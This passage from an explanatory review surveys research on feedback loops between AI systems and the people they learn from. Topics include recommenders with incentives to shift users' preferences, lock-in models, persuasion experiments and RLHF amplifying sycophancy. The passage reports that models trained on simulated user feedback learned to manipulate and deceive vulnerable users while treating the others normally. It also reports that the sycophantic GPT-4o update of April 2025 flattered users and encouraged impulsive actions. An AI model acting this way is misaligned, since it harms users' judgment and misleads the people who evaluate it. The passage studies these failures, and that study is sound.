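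The result depends on adding up points from two versions of Bob as if they were on the same scale. Even if original Bob scored the first exposure at −1,000 to show how much he minded, influencing him would still produce a higher total at horizons of 13 steps or more. Conspiracy-theorist Bob could also raise his own scores in response, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this escalation has no natural end.

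They also prove a more general result for people who have two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the average reward in the second state can be higher than the best average in the first, the best strategy over a long enough horizon is to move the person to the second. The proof assumes that the effect of each action is certain and known.

### Holding on to the original preferences

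An alternative is to judge every step by the preferences a person had at the start. If Bob starts with his original views, the recommender then leaves them unchanged. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will push him back toward them if he returns to his original views.

Retraining may not free Bob because, as a conspiracy theorist, he asks for more of the same, so the new data lead to the same system. That system is a stable model in the sense of performative prediction. This is lock-in, a state in which a belief or value stays dominant because the feedback loop keeps reinforcing it. Carroll and colleagues give the more everyday example of a therapy chatbot whose user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves those preferences may encourage the patterns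 even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

An AI system that serves someone's original preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant motivates him to become one, and he finds he hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him anyway, because only his old ambition counts towards its reward.

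### How far ahead a system plans

No single planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people. A recommender that plans only two steps ahead leaves original Bob alone, because a short horizon gives slow influence too little time to be carried out or rewarded. But a short horizon also makes a system ignore delayed harms. A misleading headline gets a click now and makes the reader trust the site less later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it and one that plans further may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon, however, could allow a system to discover ways of making its users addicted.

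A developer can also lengthen the horizon by accident, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In one of their tests, a program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round, so the program could reduce its later errors by making a worse guess now.

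Ordinary training did not exploit this opportunity, because it was based only on the current error. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Programs that had made the bad guess earlier now had the smallest errors, so the outer loop copied them. This changed the behavior completely, although the researchers still measured error the same way.

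Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked the article at the top. Adding the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner. It also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and it increased the overall change in interests. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. Only recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent caused more change with the outer loop than without it. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built these changes in users into the simulation. They show that a different training method can speed up the changes, but they don't show that real readers behave this way.

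Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders. Their simulated users gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected to see. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. Both recommenders drove tastes towards one spot, but the long-horizon one did so more strongly.

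The long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. But its choices scored −0.08 when judged by users' initial tastes, against 1.99 for the short-sighted one's. Penalizing the long-horizon recommender for moving users away from their initial tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, raised its score on initial tastes to 6.21. The penalty also lowered engagement to 5.28, about 30 percent below the version without it. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which shifting users' tastes would increase engagement, and they note that this may not be true of real settings.

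### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

If no horizon is safe, developers have to decide which version of a person should judge the system. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives.

| Objective | What the system tries to achieve | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Approval at each step from the person as they are then | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
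| Final reward | Approval of the whole history from the person as they are at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so influencing Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | Approval from the person as they were at the start | Can freeze their preferences, or make them miserable for the sake of an old ambition |
| Natural shifts reward | Approval from the person as they would have been without the system | Cannot aim for any improvement beyond that, and still pushes the poet into poetry |
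| Constrained real-time reward | Approval at each step, while leaving preferences to develop as they would have without the system | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Approval of the next step only | Limits what the system can do, and still favours clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Approval according to one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Requires someone to choose that set, and can still move the person away from it |
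| ParetoUD | An outcome that every version of the person likes at least as much as inaction, and that nobody could improve for one version without making it worse for another | Often allows only inaction |

They consider standard RLHF most similar to final reward, because raters judge an answer after it may have influenced them, for example by flattery or by leaving something out. The match is approximate, since real raters usually compare short answers and may not change their minds.

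ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, guarantees that the system will not leave any version of a person worse off than if it had done nothing. But it gives a veto to every version of the person that the system could bring about, including conspiracy-theorist Bob, who might never have existed without the system. Like the natural shifts and constrained objectives, it also requires a clear idea of what doing nothing means, and a recommender that must put something at the top of the screen may have no neutral choice.

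### The same numbers with opposite answers

Diana is lying on the couch, tired. A personal-trainer app can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is exercising and full of energy, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Her scores are the same as Bob's, and the app's actions change her state of mind exactly as the recommender's actions change his.

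A rule that uses only the numbers must therefore treat the two cases alike. It either nudges Diana and makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, or leaves both alone. Many people would want to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues use these cases to argue that the mathematics of a decision process may not be enough to determine which preferences should count, even if a correct answer exists.

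One reply is that the description leaves out the facts that distinguish the cases. For example, Diana might have asked for nudges in advance, while Bob might have learned falsehoods. The researchers accept that a complete description could settle the matter, but doubt that developers could get all the relevant facts from people's ratings. Their formalism also can't directly record that someone objects to being influenced, rather than to a particular action.

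Kanwal and Tran (2026) later reached a similar conclusion in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that developers must make some assumption about which changing preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

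### Counting the same evidence twice

Beliefs can also lock in, even when nobody gains from it, if people and an AI system each treat the other's opinion as independent evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models $n$ users and one AI system, all estimating the same unknown number. Each takes a new, imprecise measurement at every step. The users don't talk to one another, but the AI learns from all of them and they all learn from it.

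Each estimate comes with a degree of confidence, which is one divided by its variance. Under Bayes' theorem, someone who combines independent pieces of evidence of this kind should add up the confidence they carry. Suppose the AI accepts a fraction $a$ of each user's confidence, and each user accepts a fraction $b$ of the AI's. These fractions measure trust. If $p_t$ is the confidence that comes from one's own measurements up to step $t$, the AI's confidence $A$ and each user's confidence $U$ develop as follows:

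$$A_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + n a\,U_t, \qquad U_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + b\,A_t.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$A_{t+2} = p_{t+2} + n a\,p_{t+1} + n a b\,A_t.$$

The AI's old confidence thus returns to it after two steps, multiplied by $nab$. If $nab$ is greater than 1, this repeated confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from real measurements grows only linearly. Early errors then outweigh all later evidence, and the group settles permanently on a false value. If $nab$ is 1 or less, the group's estimate approaches the truth. With 100 users and trust of 0.1 in each direction, $nab$ is exactly 1.

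The cause is double counting. Suppose one user has evidence worth one unit of confidence, there are 100 users, and trust is 0.2 in each direction. The AI takes 0.2 units from that user, and each of the 100 users then takes 0.04 units from the AI. Together they gain four units of confidence without any new evidence. When the AI learns from all of them again, the four units become 16. After ten rounds, the original evidence has been counted about a million times. If trust were 0.1 in each direction, one unit would produce only one unit in each round.

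Qiu and colleagues checked the threshold by running 15 simulations at each of three values of $nab$. At 0.9, beliefs converged on the truth. At 1.0, they moved towards it but became overconfident, and at 1.1 they converged on a false value every time.

With millions of users, the threshold seems easy to pass unless trust falls enough as the group grows. If an AI gives all its users together the weight of one person, $a$ is $1/n$ and $nab$ is $b$, so lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than their own judgement. The researchers acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. Users could also check facts elsewhere, and the AI could learn from sources other than its users.

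The theorem also doesn't show how wrong the final belief will be, because any belief that isn't exactly right counts as false. In this model the users' errors are independent, so with 100 users the early errors largely cancel out, and the group could settle very close to the truth. A large error would be more likely if something had misled many users in the same direction. Applying the result to human values requires a further argument, because there may be no true value to measure.

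### One hundred language-model agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used 100 copies of the language model GPT-4.1 Nano as agents and gave them opinions on four topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One topic was whether the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, another copy of the model acted as an adviser, reading all the opinions and sending back a combined statement. The agents' instructions described the adviser as an expert, and each agent revised its opinion according to its assigned level of trust.

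A stronger model then placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics the opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9, and the researchers report that this held across eight runs. On Ginsburg, the agents began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds they were close together at around 0.9.

The convergence fits the theory, but the theory does not predict the extreme position. In the formal model, the AI's belief is a weighted average, so two camps of equal size and confidence should end up near the middle. The language model probably added a bias of its own, such as favouring whichever view was slightly more popular. Hashemi and colleagues found that language models followed the crowd several times as strongly as people did when choosing songs, so a group of real users might converge much less. Repeating the simulation with an adviser that ignored the agents' opinions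 would help separate the effect of the loop from the language model's own bias.

### Values that lag behind a changing world

A Google DeepMind model from July 2026 gives every user a personal assistant. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent a user's values as a position $V$, the assistant's picture of those values as $M$, and the values that best suit current conditions as $E$. For a single user, the two update rules are

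$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = \lambda(V-M).$$

Under the first rule, the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of them with strength $\alpha$, while experience pulls the user towards $E$ with strength $w$. Under the second, the assistant updates its picture at learning rate $\lambda$. This picture is always somewhat out of date because the assistant learns from what the user valued in the past.

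Suppose conditions change at a constant speed $v$. Eventually $V$ and $M$ move at that speed too, each some distance behind. The second rule then gives $V - M = v/\lambda$. Putting this into the first rule gives the distance between the user and current conditions,

$$E - V = \frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v,$$

which is the result that Tomašev and colleagues report. Dividing by $v$ turns the distance into a number of steps. With their default $w$ of 0.05, the lags are as follows.

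| Assistant's pull ($\alpha$) | Assistant's learning rate ($\lambda$) | User's lag in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 220 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 (default) | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

At the default settings, the assistant doubles the lag. Faster tracking reduces the lag, but never below 20 steps, which is the lag for a user without an assistant, because the assistant is assumed only to pull people towards their past values. An assistant that also told its user how conditions had changed would in effect raise $w$, and could shorten the lag.

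The formula also assumes that conditions keep moving in one direction. In the paper's simulations of gradual change, conditions wander at random, so many of the movements cancel out. At the default speed of 0.002 per step, a user without an assistant would lag 0.04 units behind conditions that change steadily, but typically only about 0.006 units behind conditions that change at random.

Sudden changes produce a similar delay. In a simulated shock, people with a weak assistant ($\alpha = 0.1$) recovered quickly, while people with a strong one ($\alpha = 0.5$) stayed far from the new conditions. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but under the two rules above, the user always catches up eventually if conditions stop changing. The lock-in in Qiu and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, is permanent. With the other settings at their defaults, half the gap closes in about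 14 steps without an assistant, 25 with the weak one and 80 with the strong one.

The two models also seem to conflict on learning from users. In the theorem, greater trust in users makes lock-in more likely, whereas in the DeepMind model a higher learning rate shortens the delay. The results differ because the DeepMind assistant replaces its old picture of a single user with a newer one and never counts a repeated opinion as additional evidence. The DeepMind researchers warn, however, that a high learning rate could make the system oscillate. It could also lead an assistant to follow random changes in people's answers, like those Keswani and colleagues found when they asked about the same kidney patients more than once.

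Users may not notice that their assistant is slowing the change in their values, because in the model, how often they use it depends only on how accurate its picture of those values is. At the default settings with steady change, the picture is accurate enough that they use the assistant more than 99 percent of the time, even though both the picture and their values lag behind conditions. This lag can also slow society as a whole if institutions adapt to what people value. If institutions respond to people as strongly as people respond to conditions, then by the paper's formula conditions change at half their original speed without assistants and at a third of it with assistants at the default settings.

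Lag counts as a loss in all these results because the model defines $E$ as the best values for current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some social changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect them from such changes. They also cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a rational choice should weigh the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. An assistant that learns only from the past gives future selves no weight. But someone must still set the weights in Pettigrew's approach, and in Bob's case the recommender helps determine what his future self will value.

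## Experiments and usage records of AI influence on opinions and ratings

For a feedback loop to form between an AI system and the people it learns from, the system's output must change what people think, and training on their reactions must change its output. Researchers have tested both effects in experiments, but almost always separately.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether autocomplete can change opinions. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest saw suggestions from the language model GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

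Participants who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue its side. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of unaided writers. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. Few people noticed the bias. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30 percent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

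Participants gave their opinion soon after writing, so some may just have wanted to be consistent with their own post. The experiment also had no later survey to show whether the shift lasted.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger study that several of the same researchers published in March 2026. In its first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those who wrote with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, or about an eighth of the scale's range. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole effect.

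Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. Seeing a suggestion may therefore be enough to influence someone, but these people chose to reject the suggestions rather than being randomly assigned to do so, and they may have differed from the unaided writers in other ways. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who write with AI spend less time recalling their own ideas and more time evaluating the AI's. This may explain the shift, since even people who reject a suggestion have to think about it first.

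The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, fracking or genetically modified organisms. The opinions of those who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, while those of unaided writers did not change. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards reduced the shift. Like the 2023 study, this one measured only short-term effects.

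Warnings may work better against a chatbot that tries to persuade people in conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), randomly chosen participants read a general warning before talking to a language model that tried to change their minds, and the warning gave them some protection. People may find it easier to resist an argument made in conversation than one that appears in the middle of a sentence they are writing.

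### Conversations meant to persuade

The largest persuasion study so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people's ratings 11.8 points further than those of a control group. By comparison, Rothschild and Malhotra moved support for a policy by about 8 points when they raised its published popularity from 20 to 80 percent.

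A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points. Most of the change had disappeared, but what remained was substantial for one short conversation.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models given a basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal details about the user added less than half a point. The instructions and training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

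One of those training methods shows how easily a developer can optimise a system to change minds. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion, rather than how highly people would rate it. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

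*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four more experiments, with 6,923 participants, comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. The table shows how far different persuaders moved opinions in the first two experiments, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
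| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13–14 |

The unlimited AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Limiting the AI to human speed and length eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, so the lead probably came from how much information it could deliver. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children.

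Conversations with AI can also change what people do without changing their opinions much. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), talking to a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. The models and strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that changed behavior most, and the two effects were uncorrelated. So a developer who sees users acting differently can't assume their opinions have changed to match.

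In all these conversations, researchers had told the AI to persuade the study participants. The results show how much influence a conversation can have, but they do not measure the influence of an ordinary assistant when someone asks it for a recipe or help with a contract.

### How training on ratings can favour agreement

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on human preferences makes sycophancy worse. They consider a user who has expressed a false belief and a model that can either agree with the user or correct them.

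In an idealised version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each answer $y$ according to its score $r(y)$ from the reward model:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities before and after training, and $\beta$ is how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model agrees with the user's mistake 20 percent of the time before training. If the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction, agreement rises to 40 percent when $\beta$ is 1 and to 65 percent when $\beta$ is 2. If it scores correction one point higher, agreement falls to 3 percent when $\beta$ is 2. So the same training method can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answer the reward model scores higher.

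The reward model learns this preference from the people who compare answers. But agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score, for example if one very heavy loss outweighs nine narrow wins.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

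For most of the questions tested, the reward favored correcting the user. Even so, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer endorses a false belief. This requires a reliable way to detect such answers, and they have not tested whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of RLHF.

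They also suspect that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. This is untested, but chatbots with thumbs-up buttons collect ratings this way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target those users and treat the others normally, so tests on typical users could miss the behavior. Real users may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones.

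### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added user ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and released the updated model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

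OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

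Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. People liked the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. If the comparison counted approval as success, it could not have exposed the problem, because a flattering model can win approval.

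The episode is good evidence that a model can pass such tests and still serve its users badly, but weaker evidence about the cause. The update combined several changes, including ones to how the model used its memory of earlier chats, and OpenAI's account does not include the effect of removing only the user ratings. OpenAI also withdrew the model within days, which left little time for it to change users' views and for those changes to affect later training.

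### How people rate sycophantic answers

Experiments with random assignment support OpenAI's view that users reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested 11 AI models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose posts where the forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

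The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

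The same conversation changed people's judgment and raised their ratings. But the participants rated the AI after it had influenced them, so the experiment cannot show whether they liked the answers because they had come to agree with them or simply because they enjoyed the support. Another 804 people read a single answer to an imaginary dispute and also rated the sycophantic version about 9 percent higher. They had no stake in the dispute, which suggests that people can prefer such answers without feeling flattered.

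People may reward sycophancy without recognising it. According to The Transmitter, participants in this research often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, not that it gave the most useful advice. A rating button that records only approval would not distinguish between these reasons.

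In the same comparison, 45.4 percent of people chose one of the other two. Sycophancy also doesn't always make people more extreme. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested a chatbot similar to ChatGPT on 30 decision tasks. The chatbot was sycophantic on average, yet talking to it made people's choices less polarised. It may have raised opposing considerations while still favouring the user's side.

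In extreme cases, heavy flattery can continue throughout a conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5 percent of messages. These logs come from research on delusional conversations, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. They also can't show how much the flattery contributed to the delusions, because people with grand ideas may prompt more flattery.

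### Topics in users' messages

Usage records can cover months of a person's AI use, whereas experiments last minutes or weeks. Qiu and colleagues, who proved the lock-in theorem, also looked for signs of a feedback loop in WildChat. This dataset contains roughly 838,000 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT, collected on an independent website over about a year.

The researchers used a language model to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, then arranged them in a tree from general to specific. To measure diversity, they picked random pairs of concepts and found the smallest category containing both. Two concepts about abortion law share a narrow category, while a concept about abortion and one about tax may share only a very broad one. The main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

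Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to the older GPT-3.5. To test whether new versions contributed, the researchers looked for a sudden change in the trend on the day the website switched to one. With the available data, they could test three switches, and the trend turned downwards at all three. Other measures of diversity gave less consistent results. At one of the switches, for example, a measure based on the spread of topics turned slightly upwards.

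A changing user base could explain some of this. If a new version attracts many people who want help with the same kind of task, the messages become less diverse even if nobody's interests change. Gradual changes in the user base should not change the trend abruptly on one particular day, but a new version could suddenly change who uses the site.

To address this, the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and compared each person's messages before and after the switches. Diversity fell on all six measures, but the decline was statistically significant on only two and narrowly missed significance on the main one. This is some evidence that the same people asked about a narrower range of topics, but the decline could be due to chance, and the result may not hold for the other 99 percent of users.

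Even a clear decline among the same users would leave the cause uncertain. A new version may be better at some tasks, refuse more questions or give longer answers, and each of these could change what people ask about. The trend could change in the same way even if OpenAI had trained the new version on no user data. The analysis therefore cannot show that the model had learned from people's earlier beliefs and passed them back. The topics people ask about also do not show their opinions, since people who all ask about abortion can hold many different views on it. Qiu and colleagues describe their findings as early evidence and call for randomised experiments.

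*An Engine Not a Camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024), a field study of search engines, shows how researchers outside a company can run such an experiment. The researchers built a browser extension that rearranged volunteers' search results at random and recorded their clicks, to measure performative power, which is how far a platform can change people's behavior by changing its system. When the top result moved down one place, it lost a large share of its clicks. Because the order was random, differences in the quality of the results cannot explain the drop. But the experiment measured clicks rather than opinions, and people may click on the top link without preferring it. A similar extension could alter chatbot answers at random, as Qiu and colleagues suggest.

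### Words that models and people share

Changes in word use are easier to trace than changes in opinion. Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human feedback is responsible. They had two versions of Meta's Llama model continue nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts, one version from before training on human preferences and one from after. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the first version's text and 51.4 times in the second's.

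The two versions differ in other ways, so the researchers also tested raters' preferences directly. They recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer parts of the world. Participants compared pairs of abstracts with similar content and length but different numbers of the overused words. The researchers excluded careless participants, and 52.4 percent of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the abstract with more of these words.

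Such a small preference can have a large effect if training optimises for it strongly enough. Under the formula for idealised RLHF, a model that starts out equally likely to write either version would write the favoured one 72 percent of the time when $\beta$ is 10. The favoured version's lead would grow from 4.8 points among raters to about 45 points in the model's output.

The words also appear to have spread to human speech. In *Empirical evidence of large language model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura and colleagues examined recordings of academic talks on YouTube and found that speakers used words associated with ChatGPT more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts they had drafted with a chatbot. Juzek and Ward note that almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before language models arrived, so part of the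 increase would probably have happened anyway.

The feedback could also be negative. When an abstract contained "nuanced", 46.6 percent of ratings favoured the version with more of the overused words, compared with 54.5 percent for the other pairs. The researchers, who had not planned this comparison, suggest that the word may have stood out and put readers off. If people come to associate a word with AI and give lower ratings to text that contains it, training on their ratings will make models use it less.

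### How much of the loop anyone has observed

For the full loop to occur, an AI system must change people, their changed reactions must alter the next system, and that system must change people again. The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | What researchers have measured | What they have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| AI output changes people | Opinions and some actions, in large randomised experiments | The effect of months of ordinary use |
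| People reward agreement | Higher ratings for sycophantic answers, in randomised experiments | How much of the higher rating comes from a changed opinion |
| Ratings change the AI | The effect of reward models on which answers a system gives | How much user ratings contributed to the GPT-4o update |
| Changed people alter the next AI | Nothing directly | The whole step |

The laboratory study *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closest to testing the whole loop. People judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and at first leaned slightly towards one answer. An AI trained on such judgments was also biased. New participants then made their own judgments, saw the AI's answer and could change their minds. They changed their minds in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and interacting with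 it made their judgments more biased. The study did not complete the loop by training another AI on these participants' answers and testing it on a third group. Judging faces for a few seconds is also very different from forming moral or political values.

The missing step, from users' views to the next assistant's, would determine whether a small lead grows. As a rough calculation, suppose an assistant that always supports a view raises its users' support for that view by 12 points compared with an assistant that never does. If each new assistant supports the view exactly as often as its users do, the feedback slope is only 0.12, and the loop settles close to where it started. But if training multiplies small leads by about nine, as in the example with overused words, the slope is about 1.1, and a small lead would grow with each round of training.

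That result assumes the change in opinion lasts until the next round. If only 40 percent of it remains, as Hackenburg and colleagues found a month after a single conversation, the slope falls to about 0.45 and the lead stops growing. People who talk to the same assistant every day might keep more of the change, or they might get used to its arguments and stop being swayed by them. No published experiment has lasted long enough to test this.

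## What carries over to learning values, and the designs that follow

Nobody has observed a complete feedback loop between an AI system and its users' values, so anyone predicting one has to reason partly from polls and markets, which researchers have studied for much longer. Value learning lacks some of the safeguards and some of the dangers found in polls and markets.

### Values have no election day

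British polls did badly in the 2015 and 2017 general elections and the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. A House of Lords committee then investigated the polling industry, according to UK Parliament's *Time for better oversight of polling and online political communications* (2018). The committee could compare polls going back to the 1940s with actual votes. Research World's *Polling & Politics* reports that it found no long-term decline in accuracy, but thought the three recent failures might be the start of one.

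A developer cannot run the same check on learned values. If a reward model implies that 70 percent of people prefer blunt answers, no later event reveals the true figure. The developer can ask more people, but many of them may use the same system, which may have influenced their answers. Errors are therefore harder to notice and can last longer.

This disadvantage is smaller than it looks, because an election shows only whether the last poll matched the vote, not whether the polls changed the vote. Pollsters who want to measure their influence need an unexposed group as much as AI developers do. Developers also have the advantage of being able to retrain a model when they find a problem, whereas a country rarely reruns an election.

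### Nobody profits from correcting a drift in values

The index effect faded largely because investors could profit by selling overpriced shares to index funds, and the larger the error, the more they stood to gain. Nobody earns more for correcting people's values the further they drift. Friends, teachers and campaigners argue against views they think are wrong, but they have no agreed estimate of what someone would have valued without the AI system. A rival company could offer an assistant that flatters less, but demand for it is limited because many people prefer the one that flatters them.

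In other respects, markets are more dangerous. Index funds have to buy the shares in their index, while a chatbot's users can ignore it, argue with it or leave. And in Soros's booms, rising prices gave people more to borrow against or spend, whereas a value that becomes popular gives its holders nothing similar.

### A public number and private conversations

Everyone who reads a poll sees the same figure, so journalists and rival pollsters can challenge it, as FiftyPlusOne did with Wedgewood's invented data. But usually only the user and the company can read a conversation with an assistant. If an assistant mainly influences a few vulnerable users, a survey of average opinion will probably miss the effect.

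An assistant can also return to the same subject for years and remember what the user said before. Even a short conversation can have a lasting effect. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and others in which brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In this case, the private influence corrected false beliefs.

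A published number, such as a poll result, helps people coordinate, so voters may abandon a candidate because they expect others to do the same. A private conversation with an assistant reveals little about what other people will do, so it is less likely to start a sudden rush. Different assistants may also push people in different directions, so that their effects partly cancel out, unless most people use a few models with the same bias. A drift in values would therefore probably be slower than a bank run, but harder to notice.

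### Measuring an unexposed group

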